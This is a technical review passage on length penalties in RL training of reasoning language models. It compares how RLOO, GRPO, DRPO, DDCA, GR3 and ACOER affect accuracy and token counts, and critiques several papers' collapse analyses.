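The effect is large at small values of $\alpha$. In a group of eight correct responses with $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortest response's RLOO advantage would be about 0.06, a tenth of the 0.57 that a correct response gets when half the group is correct and there is no length term. Under GRPO these advantages are 1.73 and 1, so the shortest of eight correct responses gets a larger advantage than a correct response to a question that the model solves half the time. In the experiment, dividing by the standard deviation made responses shorten rapidly and accuracy fall sharply. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), which penalizes excessive self-checking as well as length, uses RLOO partly because of this finding.

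### A longer test of the same reward

Arora and Zanette's penalty usually reduced accuracy somewhat, which leaves open whether a model can become more accurate while using less computation. Later experiments by Nohara and colleagues suggest that it sometimes can. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with Arora and Zanette's reward for 480 steps, using values of $\alpha$ up to 1. On four mathematics tests, accuracy was highest at an intermediate average length and lower for the models with the longest outputs.

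They attribute the decline at long lengths to individual responses becoming less consistent. When they sampled many responses to each question, the most common answer was right more often in the models that wrote more, but a larger share of responses gave some other answer. A moderate penalty can help by making responses agree more often. The best penalty strength differed between models and methods, so a developer would have to find it by trial.

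## When a long correct answer scores below the group average

Arora and Zanette's reward always gives a correct response a higher score than a wrong one. Training uses advantages, which compare each reward with the group's average, so a long correct response can still fall below the average and become less likely. Li and colleagues call this the root cause of the accuracy loss from length penalties, and they built DRPO to prevent it. But at the penalty strengths developers normally use, correct responses fall below the average mostly on questions the model already solves.

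### The six responses at different penalty strengths

In Li and colleagues' version of the six-response example, the length penalty leaves A, B and C with rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the three wrong responses get 0. The mean is 0.255, so C, which is right but long, falls below it. Its GRPO advantage drops from +1 to −0.17. (That figure divides by $G-1$ in the standard deviation. Dividing by $G$ gives −0.18.)

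These rewards come from Arora and Zanette's formula with $\alpha = 1$, just outside the range they allow. With $\alpha = 0.4$, their strongest setting, C's reward is 0.68, well above the group mean of 0.40. In this group, C's reward falls below the mean only if $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.91.

The solve rate matters as much as $\alpha$. The group's mean reward is $p\,\bar r$, where $p$ is the solve rate and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the correct responses. The next table shows C's reward minus the group mean at different solve rates, assuming that the correct responses keep the same mix of lengths.

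| Solve rate | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.4$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.68 | +0.48 | +0.07 |
| 50% | +0.44 | +0.28 | −0.05 |
| 75% | +0.21 | +0.08 | −0.18 |
| 87.5% | +0.09 | −0.02 | −0.24 |
| 100% | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.31 |

At $\alpha = 0.4$, C scores below the group average once about 85% of the group's responses are correct. A correct response that is an extreme outlier in length can do so at slightly under 80%. Below 60%, no correct response can score below average, because each one earns more than $1-\alpha = 0.6$ and the average can't exceed the fraction correct. With groups of eight and $\alpha$ of 0.2 or less, a correct response scores below average only when all eight responses are correct.

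### Intended pressure and real harm

The sign of a response's advantage matters less than how its reward compares with those of the other responses. Subtracting the other responses' mean reward, as RLOO does, reduces noise without changing the average update. Without the subtraction, at $\alpha = 1$, C would have a weight of +0.2 and become more likely each time the model wrote it. But it would become less likely each time the model wrote A or B, which have larger weights, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. Over many groups, the result would be the same as with the subtraction.

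On a question that the model nearly always solves, a length penalty is meant to make long correct responses rarer. If every response is correct, the probability that short ones gain must come from longer ones.

The harm comes from penalties strong enough to push a long correct answer below the group average on questions the model often gets wrong. In the earlier comparison between a short and a long way of answering, Arora and Zanette's reward at $\alpha = 0.4$ favors the short way if it is right at least 79% as often as the long way. At $\alpha = 1$, the short way needs to be right only 37% as often. Giving up that much accuracy for shorter answers is a bad choice on almost any question, and changing the signs of the advantages would not make it a better one.

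Penalizing length on easy questions can also hurt accuracy on hard ones, because the same parameters answer both. A model that learns to skip redundant checks on easy questions may also skip them on hard questions, where they may be necessary. This may be why Arora and Zanette's smaller model lost accuracy on Logical Deduction. GRPO increases the risk because it magnifies even a small length penalty when every answer in a group is correct.

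In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) reports that when training small language models, the length reward began to penalize long correct responses once the solve rate passed two-thirds. That threshold would follow if a long correct response earned 1, other correct responses earned 1.5, and wrong ones earned 0. The group average would then be about $1.5p$, where $p$ is the solve rate, and this exceeds 1 when $p$ is above 2/3. Vollmer's fix is one line of code that raises any negative advantage of a correct response to zero. This removes the direct push against long correct responses, but they still lose probability when shorter ones gain it.

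### How DRPO weights the responses

DRPO (Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization) goes further and never compares the length rewards of right responses with the scores of wrong ones. Li and colleagues start from the model's current distribution over right responses, $\pi^+$, and look for a distribution $P$ that favors short ones without moving too far from it:

$$\max_P \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[1 - \frac{\ell(y)}{L}\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi^+).$$

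Here $L$ is the maximum length, KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution, in which $P(y)$ is proportional to $\pi^+(y)\,e^{(1-\ell(y)/L)/\lambda}$. The trainer therefore needs no new data. The right responses in the group already come from $\pi^+$, so it only has to give each one the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\ell_i/(\lambda L)}}{\sum_{k\ \text{right}} e^{-\ell_k/(\lambda L)}}.$$

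The update then moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_{i\ \text{right}} w_i \nabla s_i \;-\; \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} v_j \nabla s_j,$$

where $s$ is the average log-probability per token of a response. The weights $v_j$ on wrong responses also add up to 1 and are proportional to $e^{s_j/\tau}$, so they are larger for mistakes that the model finds likely. With $\tau = 10$, the value in the experiments, this hardly matters, because a difference of 0.3 in $s$ changes the weight by only 3%. A separate penalty stops any single update from changing the model too much.

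In the six-response example, with $L = 8{,}192$, the right responses get these weights:

| Response | Length in tokens | No length term | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| B | 2,500 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| C | 4,000 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

C's weight cannot fall below zero. If C were the only correct response in its group, its weight would be 1 whatever its length, so the length term has no effect on questions the model solves only once per group.

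The protection has limits. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a response's weight halves with about every 570 extra tokens, on hard questions as well as easy ones. If a group's two correct responses are 4,000 and 7,000 tokens long, the longer one gets about 2.5% of the weight, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Li and colleagues suggest a larger $\lambda$ for harder questions as future work. If training includes a group with no wrong responses, nothing balances the positive weights, so its long responses lose probability to its short ones, much as they would under GRPO.

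### DRPO's results

Li and colleagues trained three models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used about 40,000 mathematics questions, eight responses per question and a limit of 8,000 tokens. They ran each method for 1,000 steps, tested it every 200, and reported the most accurate checkpoint.

On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses shrank by 77%, from 1,563 tokens to 356, and its accuracy fell by 1.1%. The next method shortened responses by 68% and lowered accuracy by 4.3%. Averaged over four tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses shrank by 51% and its accuracy fell by 2.6%, whereas RLOO-LP, Arora and Zanette's method, shortened responses by 38% and lowered accuracy by 7.1%. These figures compare each method with a version of itself that has no length term.

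Li and colleagues combine length and accuracy in one score. They take the percentage cut in tokens and subtract ten times any percentage loss in accuracy, or add three times any gain. For example, a method that uses 10% fewer tokens with 1% less accuracy scores zero. The table gives the scores, as fractions, for the setting of each method that did best on average.

| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME |
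|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | RLOO-LP | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.28 | −0.69 |
| 1.5B | DRPO | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.10 | −0.73 |
| 7B | RLOO-LP | 0.39 | 0.23 | −0.05 | −0.53 |
| 7B | DRPO | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.25 | −0.46 |
| 8B | RLOO-LP | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 8B | DRPO | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

DRPO beat RLOO-LP on GSM8K with every model. On AIME, the hardest test, the two methods were close for the smaller models, and RLOO-LP did better with the 8-billion-parameter model. So DRPO did not mainly preserve long reasoning on hard questions, where protecting it would matter most.

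The best RLOO-LP runs used $\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2. With eight responses per question, these settings give correct responses negative advantages only when all eight are correct. The reversal in the example, where half the responses are correct, therefore can't explain RLOO-LP's losses. Groups with all correct responses might explain them, but DRPO also uses a different objective and a different limit on each update, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

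On logic puzzles, DRPO cut the smallest model's responses from 2,095 tokens to 1,400 with no loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues also compare the same model's answers to a word problem about the profit from renovating a house. Without the length term, the model used 4,497 tokens and stated an answer 19 times, six of them wrong. With the length term, it reached the same correct answer in 455 tokens and still checked its work.

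### Negative signals in other designs

Li and colleagues applied six published rewards to an invented group of ten responses. Eight are correct, with lengths from 1,200 to 6,400 tokens, and two short ones are wrong. The advantages in the first row were calculated with RLOO and those in the other rows with GRPO, so their sizes aren't directly comparable between the first row and the rest.

| Design | What it compares length with | Right responses with a negative advantage | Lowest advantage of a right response | Advantages of the wrong responses |
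|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO-LP, $\alpha = 0.4$ | Other right responses | 1 | −0.02 | −0.72 |
| LASER-D | A target that depends on difficulty | 1 | −0.25 | −1.94 |
| ALP | Nothing, but charges more on easier questions | 1 | −0.32 | about −1.9 |
| L1-Max | A limit stated in the prompt | 2 | −1.48 | −1.48 |
| ShorterBetter | The shortest right response in the group | 2 | −2.53 | −0.28 and −0.35 |
| HAPO | The shortest right response seen so far | 6 | −0.10 | −1.12 and −1.57 |

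HAPO is the worst by their count, and they suggest that this explains its large accuracy losses. ShorterBetter's result seems more serious because its two longest correct responses score below both wrong ones, so training would discourage a correct 3,600-token solution more than a wrong 1,200-token guess. RLOO-LP's single case is a response almost twice as long as the next longest, in a group that is 80% correct, and its advantage is practically zero.

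### Dilution and difficulty

*Think Dense, Not Long* locates the trouble elsewhere. It considers a correct-only penalty of $\gamma$ per token, under which a right response earns $1-\gamma\ell$. Subtracting the group's mean gives

$$(1-p) - \gamma\,(\ell - p\,\bar\ell),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the right responses. The paper argues that $\ell$ should be compared with $\bar\ell$, but wrong responses, which carry no length term, dilute the comparison to $p\,\bar\ell$. If half the group is right and right responses average 3,000 tokens, the formula compares each one with 1,500. A response of exactly average length then loses reward for being long.

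The algebra is correct, but the damage looks limited. The scores of two right responses still differ by $\gamma$ times their difference in length, whatever the solve rate. Dilution shrinks the gap between right and wrong responses. This effect is largest when few responses are right, which is also when a right response is least likely to score below the mean. If one response in eight is right and it has 3,000 tokens, a penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens puts it 0.61 above the mean instead of 0.88. Under GRPO, even that loss disappears, because a lone right response in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65 at any length.

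The second fault the paper identifies is that a fixed $\gamma$ does not adjust for difficulty. The penalty is largest on hard questions, whose solutions need to be long, and may be too weak to remove unnecessary length on easy ones.

The remedy, DDCA (Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage), computes two advantages and combines them:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} - \beta\, p\,\Bigl(\sigma(z_i) - \text{mean of } \sigma(z_k) \text{ over the other right responses}\Bigr).$$

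The first part is the ordinary RLOO advantage for correctness. The second is a length term that uses Arora and Zanette's standardized length $z$ and sigmoid $\sigma$. It compares correct responses only with each other, and the result is multiplied by the solve rate $p$. Wrong responses get no length term. In the six-response example with $\beta = 0.3$, the correct responses A, B and C get advantages of +0.65, +0.62 and +0.53, and each wrong response keeps its −0.6.

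DDCA can still give a correct response a negative advantage. If seven of eight responses are correct and $\beta = 0.5$, one very long correct response can get an advantage of about −0.09. But the pressure to shorten responses is strongest on easy questions and fades on hard ones, as intended.

The experiments used two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of which, DeepScaleR, had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Each cell gives accuracy and average token count.

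| Model and method | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, before training | 81.2%, 1,683 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 65.0%, 6,612 |
| RLOO, no length term | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 68.1%, 6,061 |
| GRPO, linear penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 64.6%, 4,747 |
| TLMRE | 84.3%, 1,826 | 25.0%, 11,465 | 66.8%, 6,205 |
| DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 68.5%, 4,908 |
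| DeepScaleR, before training | 86.9%, 1,700 | 31.1%, 8,301 | 72.5%, 4,522 |
| RLOO, no length term | 87.2%, 1,424 | 30.8%, 7,994 | 72.5%, 4,182 |
| GRPO, linear penalty | 77.2%, 224 | 27.5%, 6,437 | 68.3%, 2,981 |
| TLMRE | 86.4%, 785 | 29.2%, 6,879 | 71.0%, 3,431 |
| DDCA | 86.9%, 672 | 29.8%, 6,109 | 72.2%, 3,095 |

DDCA was more accurate than TLMRE on average and used fewer tokens with both models. The DDCA paper highlights a 60% saving on GSM8K, but that figure applies only to DeepScaleR, and the saving with the other model was 28%. TLMRE is probably Arora and Zanette's method, since the name matches the initials of their paper's title, although the DDCA paper credits it to two other researchers.

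The linear penalty did the most damage on GSM8K, where most responses are correct and dilution should be smallest. GRPO's division by the standard deviation in all-correct groups is a more likely cause than dilution. The other methods in the table use RLOO, which avoids this division.

The paper also reports tests of DDCA with each part removed in turn. Without the scaling by solve rate, accuracy on AIME fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, while accuracy on MATH500 barely changed. This is fairly good evidence for easing the penalty on hard questions, although 4.6 points on a 30-question exam is little more than one question.

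The evidence on dilution is weaker. When the length comparison included wrong responses, the model wrote longer responses (3,973 tokens instead of 3,248 on MATH500), and accuracy changed by about a point or less on both tests. The paper attributes the extra length to dilution weakening the pressure to be brief. But it originally argued that dilution makes the penalty too harsh, which should make responses shorter.

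### Multiplying the reward

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* accepts that some long right responses will score below average and tries to limit which ones. Its method, GR3 (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat R = R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is now the average length of the whole group. If $R$ is 1 or 0, this is just a correct-only penalty. Multiplication makes a difference when the reward is a graded score, as in training a chatbot on predicted human preferences, because a poor response then gains little from being short.

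When every response in a group is right, some must get negative advantages, however small $\alpha$ is. The paper argues that this also holds when only most of the group is right, but a single wrong response lowers the mean, and a small enough penalty then leaves every right response above it.

GR3 instead protects a typical right response, one of average length. Its developers tried several values of $\alpha$ early in training and kept the largest at which such a response stayed at or above the group's mean at least 99.9% of the time. For mathematics this gave $\alpha = 0.33$. If the other right responses are near average length, a right response then turns negative when

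$$\frac{\ell}{\bar\ell} > \frac{1.33/p - 1}{0.33}.$$

When 15 of 16 responses are correct, a correct response scores below the group average if it is longer than about 1.3 times the average length. The threshold rises to 2.3 times at a solve rate of 75% and about 5 times at 50%. In groups where every response is correct, a response of average length always scores below the mean unless the lengths are identical, so GR3 leaves those groups out. This also removes the groups in which GRPO most magnifies a small length penalty.

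The results are the best of the three designs. These are for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens | 39.4%, 14,032 | 92.1%, 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1%, 11,079 | 44.7%, 12,540 | 92.1%, 5,006 |
| GR3 | 60.1%, 7,923 | 46.9%, 8,582 | 94.0%, 1,764 |

GR3 was more accurate than GRPO on all three tests and used 28% to 65% fewer tokens. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, it used 32% fewer tokens and scored slightly lower (41.6 against 42.4). GR3 doesn't separate correct responses from incorrect ones when computing advantages, so getting a good result doesn't require separating them.

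The same paper reports a striking failure of Arora and Zanette's reward. After 800 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 76.0% on MATH500 at a penalty strength of 0.01, and 60.5% at 0.2, against 87.2% for plain GRPO. Asked to rotate the complex number $7+2i$ by 90 degrees, one of these models wrote a single faulty line of working and answered $-2i$. (The right answer is $-2+7i$.)

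The paper attributes the failure to standardizing length. On easy questions a model's responses become nearly equal in length, so one extra token can count as a large deviation. This is true, but at a penalty strength of 0.01 the deviation can lower the reward by at most 0.01. It becomes a strong signal only if the trainer also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the experiments used GRPO's advantages, which do. Response lengths were nearly the same at both strengths, 1,349 and 1,265 tokens, as expected if this division mostly cancels out the strength. This is probably the failure that Arora and Zanette chose RLOO to avoid.

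### RLOO-LP, ALP and DRPO under the same conditions

Nohara and colleagues ran the fairest test of whether separating the signals helps. They trained three models on mathematics, and one of them also on programming, using RLOO-LP, ALP and DRPO at several strengths each. Every run on a given model used the same questions, 16 responses per question and the same number of steps. They compared accuracy at the response length each run reached, so a method couldn't look better merely because its penalty was milder.

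On the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length with ALP and DRPO, as it did with RLOO-LP, and DRPO performed about as well as the other two. Doubling the response limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens didn't change the pattern, so the drop in accuracy at long lengths wasn't caused by responses being cut off.

DRPO did worse on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no earlier training in long reasoning and which the researchers used in a first version of the study. Strengthening the penalties always lowered this model's accuracy, and DRPO performed poorly compared with RLOO-LP and ALP. Nohara and colleagues attribute this to the way DRPO averages over the tokens of each response, which gives each token in a long response less weight in the update. The lengths of this model's responses to the same question varied widely, with a standard deviation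 of 110% of the mean, compared with 45% for the distilled model. Training therefore discouraged long wrong responses too little, and wrong responses became much longer than right ones. Plain GRPO, which averages in the same way, had the same problem, so the averaging is the cause, not the separate treatment of right responses.

They saw a related effect when they tried GFPO, which samples 16 responses and trains only on the eight shortest. Responses grew longer than with no length control. They think this happened because discarding the longest responses also discards the long wrong ones, so the model never learns to avoid them.

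## What happened when the penalty on wrong answers was varied

Most of the comparisons so far changed more than the treatment of wrong answers. Lee and colleagues tried to vary only the reward, and report that penalizing wrong answers for length, even at a tiny rate, makes training collapse. Many of their runs did collapse, but there is only weak evidence that the penalty on wrong answers was the cause.

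### One model, many rewards

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems. Every run lasted 1,200 steps and used GRPO with 16 responses per question and a limit of 8,192 tokens. They tested the model every 200 steps, mainly on MATH-500.

Most of their rewards fit one formula:

$$r = c + \alpha\, c\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right) - \beta\,(1-c)\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right) + r_{\text{format}}.$$

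The $\alpha$ term gives short correct responses a bonus. The $\beta$ term makes the reward for wrong responses depend on their length, so setting $\beta = 0$ limits the length penalty to correct responses. The format reward is 1 if the response marks off its chain of thought and puts its final answer in a box, and 0 otherwise.

The paper defines a run as collapsed when the average chain of thought falls below a threshold (500 tokens on MATH-500) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more.

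The model trained with the unconditioned penalty, $c - 0.3\,\ell/L$, clearly collapsed. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 68.0%, and its average length fell from 5,553 tokens to 561. Most of the accuracy loss came after step 400, when the model still scored 86.8% with 41% fewer tokens. A developer who stopped training at that point would have considered the penalty a success.

*OrderGrad* (2026) independently supports this result. It presents a training method that can score the best and the longest responses separately, and it includes a GRPO run with a penalty of 0.2 times the response length divided by the maximum of 3,072 tokens. That run also performed poorly, and its outputs collapsed. The paper's own method penalized only the two longest responses, at twice the rate, and rewarded correctness only in the top two. It removed the extremely long responses and largely kept the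 model's ability to solve a question within several attempts. Neither length penalty depended on correctness, so penalizing wrong responses need not make training fail, although the paper's method also changes how the update is computed.

Lee and colleagues then held $\alpha$ at 0.3 and varied $\beta$. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average tokens.

| Step | $\beta = 0$, first run | $\beta = 0$, second run | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.10$ |
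|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2%, 5,142 | 87.8%, 4,753 | 89.2%, 4,666 | 88.0%, 4,793 | 88.2%, 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8%, 2,571 | 55.8%, 984 | 62.4%, 881 | 56.0%, 594 | 67.8%, 1,392 |
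| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

They conclude that any length signal on wrong answers leads to collapse, and that removing it isn't always enough to prevent collapse, since one of the two correct-only runs also collapsed. Five runs are too few to support this conclusion. Even if $\beta$ had no effect, there would be a 40% chance that the one surviving run was one of the two with $\beta = 0$.

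### The surviving run on harder tests

The first correct-only run barely counts as stable. Its final accuracy was 4.2 points below its peak, slightly inside the 5% limit, and its responses were still getting shorter. It did much worse on two harder tests.

| Model | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8%, 5,553 | 76.4%, 7,958 | 30.0%, 13,298 | 55.3%, 9,579 |
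| Correct-only, first run | 84.4%, 2,255 | 70.9%, 4,149 | 10.0%, 8,191 | 33.2%, 4,767 |
| Unconditioned | 68.0%, 561 | 40.2%, 965 | 0.0%, 1,810 | 32.5%, 1,222 |

On AIME, the number of correct answers fell from nine to three, which could be partly chance. The 22-point fall on OlympiadBench is not chance, because that benchmark has 674 questions. This fall left the "stable" run level with the unconditioned one.

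The OlympiadBench figure is odd, though, because the same run lost only 5.5 points on MATH-Hard, which is also a set of competition problems. The unconditioned run lost 36 points there. Something other than lost reasoning, such as a change in how the model wrote its answers, may explain part of the OlympiadBench result. Even so, a definition of collapse based on MATH-500 alone evidently misses a lot of damage.

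### Which wrong answers lost reward

A more basic problem with the printed formula is that its wrong-answer term, $-\beta(1-\ell/L)$, penalizes short responses more than long ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, a wrong response of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 and one of 7,000 tokens loses 0.015. The cosine reward also favors longer wrong answers.

The analysis in the same paper assumes the reverse. It gives wrong responses a reward of $-\beta\ell$, so longer ones are penalized more, and argues that this pushes the model towards producing no output. The appendix is also inconsistent, because its list of exact formulas repeats the printed version while its proof assumes that the reward for a wrong answer falls with length.

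The unconditioned penalty penalizes long wrong answers more than short ones. Lee and colleagues list it as equivalent to $\beta = 0.3$, but $-0.3\,\ell/L$ equals $0.3(1-\ell/L) - 0.3$, which corresponds to $\beta = -0.3$ plus a constant. If the printed formulas are correct, the three runs with positive $\beta$ tested the opposite of an unconditioned penalty.

The timing of the collapses fits the printed formula better than the analysis. Lee and colleagues place the onset at step 600 for $\beta = 0.01$, step 800 for 0.05 and step 1,000 for 0.10. If the penalty were driving responses shorter, a larger $\beta$ should have led to an earlier collapse, but the collapse came later. The collapsed correct-only run and the $\beta = 0.01$ run are also almost indistinguishable up to step 800, with lengths within about 100 tokens of each other at every checkpoint.

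A simple explanation is that the bonus for short right answers, which all five runs shared, caused every collapse, and the wrong-answer term slowed it a little. The other possibility is that the code used the opposite sign from the paper and the order of the collapses was due to chance. The published results include only one run per setting, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

### What the division by the standard deviation can do

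Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to two forces. In groups with both right and wrong responses, the length term applies a small, constant pressure towards shorter wrong answers. In groups where every response is wrong, they argue, the advantages grow without bound as the lengths converge, which causes very large updates.

The second claim is false, as the earlier calculation for two responses showed. The proof wrongly holds the difference between two lengths fixed while letting the standard deviation of the lengths shrink to zero. With two responses, the standard deviation is half of that difference, so their ratio is constant.

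Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, prove a general version while studying film and book recommendations. For any group of $G$ responses with unequal rewards, the squared GRPO advantages add up to $G-1$ (if the standard deviation is computed by dividing by $G-1$), however small the differences in reward.

In practice the advantages eventually shrink, because Li, Jiang and colleagues used TRL, the training library Lee and colleagues also used, with 0.0001 added to the standard deviation before dividing. The next table shows how much of the full advantage an all-wrong group keeps with that constant, if the responses have the same format and the length term spans 8,192 tokens.

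| Standard deviation of length | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| 100 tokens | 55% | 92% | 97% |
| 10 tokens | 11% | 55% | 79% |

Even the smallest weight therefore has nearly its full effect while the lengths are spread out. This part of the argument is sound, but it depends on groups in which every answer is wrong. Lee and colleagues calculate that these make up only 2.8% of groups on questions the model solves 20% of the time.

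The steady pressure in mixed groups also can't do much at $\beta = 0.01$. Two wrong responses 4,000 tokens apart differ in reward by 0.005, or about 0.01 after dividing by a typical standard deviation of 0.45. Two right responses the same distance apart differ by about 0.33 after the same division, because the bonus for short right answers is 30 times stronger.

Groups in which every answer is right are a more likely source of the collapses. If the model solves a question 95% of the time, 44% of that question's groups will be of this kind. In these groups, GRPO gives the bonus its full effect however small its weight, as in Arora and Zanette's calculation. Lee and colleagues describe a second way to collapse, in which right answers become over-compressed, but they treat it as an occasional result of the random seed.

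The format reward may also have rewarded wrong responses for finishing within the 8,192-token limit, even in the "correct-only" runs. A response cut off at the limit usually has no boxed answer, so it would score a full point less than a wrong response that finished. This effect should fade once few responses reach the limit.

One of the paper's own measurements fits badly with explosive updates as the cause of collapse. In collapsing runs, the share of groups whose responses all received the same reward rose above 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. Such groups have zero advantages, so they have no effect on the model. The measurement may still be useful as an early warning.

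A length penalty with a fixed threshold favors a short wrong response over a long one when they fall on opposite sides of the threshold, because training compares rewards within a group. Lee and colleagues also argue that such penalties are immune to collapse because they are flat almost everywhere and so have no gradient with respect to length, but training never differentiates the reward. A threshold is still safer, because the pressure to shorten responses ends once every response is below it.

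Removing the division would have tested the explanation most directly. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a single setting does this, but the size of each update then depends on the raw scale of the rewards. Lee and colleagues chose to study only rewards and leave the algorithm unchanged. In Arora and Zanette's experiment with the same division, a correct-only penalty became unstable, which suggests that the setting would have mattered.

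### Fourteen results from eleven configurations

Lee and colleagues report that all 8 methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with 1 of the 6 that applied the signal only to correct answers or used a threshold. These counts add up to 14 methods, but the paper describes 11 configurations (four published baselines and seven variants) and gives formulas for nine. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though some of the 14 may be repeated runs with another seed, as with $\beta = 0$.

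GRPO-LEAD is almost certainly in the wrong group. It ended at 55.8% on MATH-500 with 1,005 tokens, and the paper lists $\beta = 0$ as the only collapse among the 6, so GRPO-LEAD must be one of the 8. But it gives every wrong answer a flat −1, both in Zhang and Zuo's paper and in the version tested here. Moving it to the group of 6 changes the collapse counts to 7 of 7 and 2 of 7.

The tested version also penalized right answers more heavily than the original. Its reward for a right answer of length $\ell$ was $e^{-\ell/L}$, whereas Zhang and Zuo use a standardized length with a weight of 0.05. If right responses of 2,000 and 6,000 tokens lie one standard deviation below and above the average, their rewards differ by 0.30 in the tested version and by 0.10 in the original. The collapse is therefore evidence about a strong correct-only penalty under GRPO, not about GRPO-LEAD as its developers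 used it.

In this comparison, ReCut, another baseline, assigns a reward of $1/\ell$ to a right response and $-1/\ell$ to a wrong one, where $\ell$ here is the total number of tokens in the response. A long wrong answer is again penalized less than a short one. Of the nine printed formulas, only the unconditioned penalty is larger for long wrong answers than for short ones, and that is the case the analysis covers.

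Counted this way, three runs in the comparison used a fixed length penalty on correct answers only. Two collapsed, and the third lost much of its accuracy on the hardest tests. These results give more reason for caution about correct-only penalties under GRPO than the headline figure of 1 in 6 does.

### ACOER: a bonus that adjusts during training

To prevent both kinds of collapse, Lee and colleagues propose ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward). Wrong responses get no length term. A right response gets

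$$1 + \alpha_t\, g\!\left(\frac{\ell}{B_t}\right), \qquad g(x) = \frac{\log\bigl(1+5(1-x)\bigr)}{\log 6},$$

where $B_t$ is a length budget and $\alpha_t$ a weight, both of which change during training.

The budget is 85% of a running average of the length of correct responses, with a minimum of 512 tokens. If correct responses average 4,000 tokens, the budget is 3,400. A 1,700-token response gets 70% of the full bonus, and a 3,400-token response gets none. As printed, the formula is undefined at 1.2 times the budget, where it takes the logarithm of zero. In this example that is 4,080 tokens, only 2% above the average, so the software must handle long responses differently, perhaps by giving them no bonus.

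The weight starts at 0.02 and stays between 0.01 and 0.5. After a 200-step warm-up, each update raises it by 2%, or lowers it by 5% if accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more over the previous 100 steps. If the weight is updated at every step, as the formula implies, it can rise from 0.02 to 0.5, well above the 0.3 used in the collapsed runs, in about 163 steps.

The reasoning behind these rules is weak. With the linear bonus that Lee and colleagues use, each token saved under a fixed maximum length is worth the same at any response length, although they say that a fixed maximum gives ever larger bonuses for small savings as responses get shorter. Their moving budget raises the value of each token saved, fourfold if the budget falls from 3,400 to 850 tokens. The budget also keeps lowering the target as the model improves, as Moonshot's comparison within the group does, until it reaches the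 512-token floor.

Lowering the penalty's weight should help in groups that mix right and wrong answers. In groups where every answer is right, GRPO cancels the weight, so lowering it changes little until the rewards are nearly equal. Lowering the weight may also come too late to help. When Wang's agents collapsed under a prediction bonus, gradually withdrawing the bonus rescued them only if the withdrawal started before the decline.

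ACOER's results are nevertheless good. The middle column shows training with no length term, measured at step 1,000.

| Test | Before training | Correctness only | ACOER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 4,091 | 88.4%, 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4%, 7,958 | 77.6%, 6,277 | 78.1%, 3,509 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0%, 13,298 | 33.3%, 11,836 | 36.7%, 8,922 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3%, 9,579 | 56.2%, 7,982 | 55.3%, 5,177 |

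ACOER used 25% to 48% fewer tokens than training on correctness alone, with about the same accuracy. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy differences between the two are not statistically significant.

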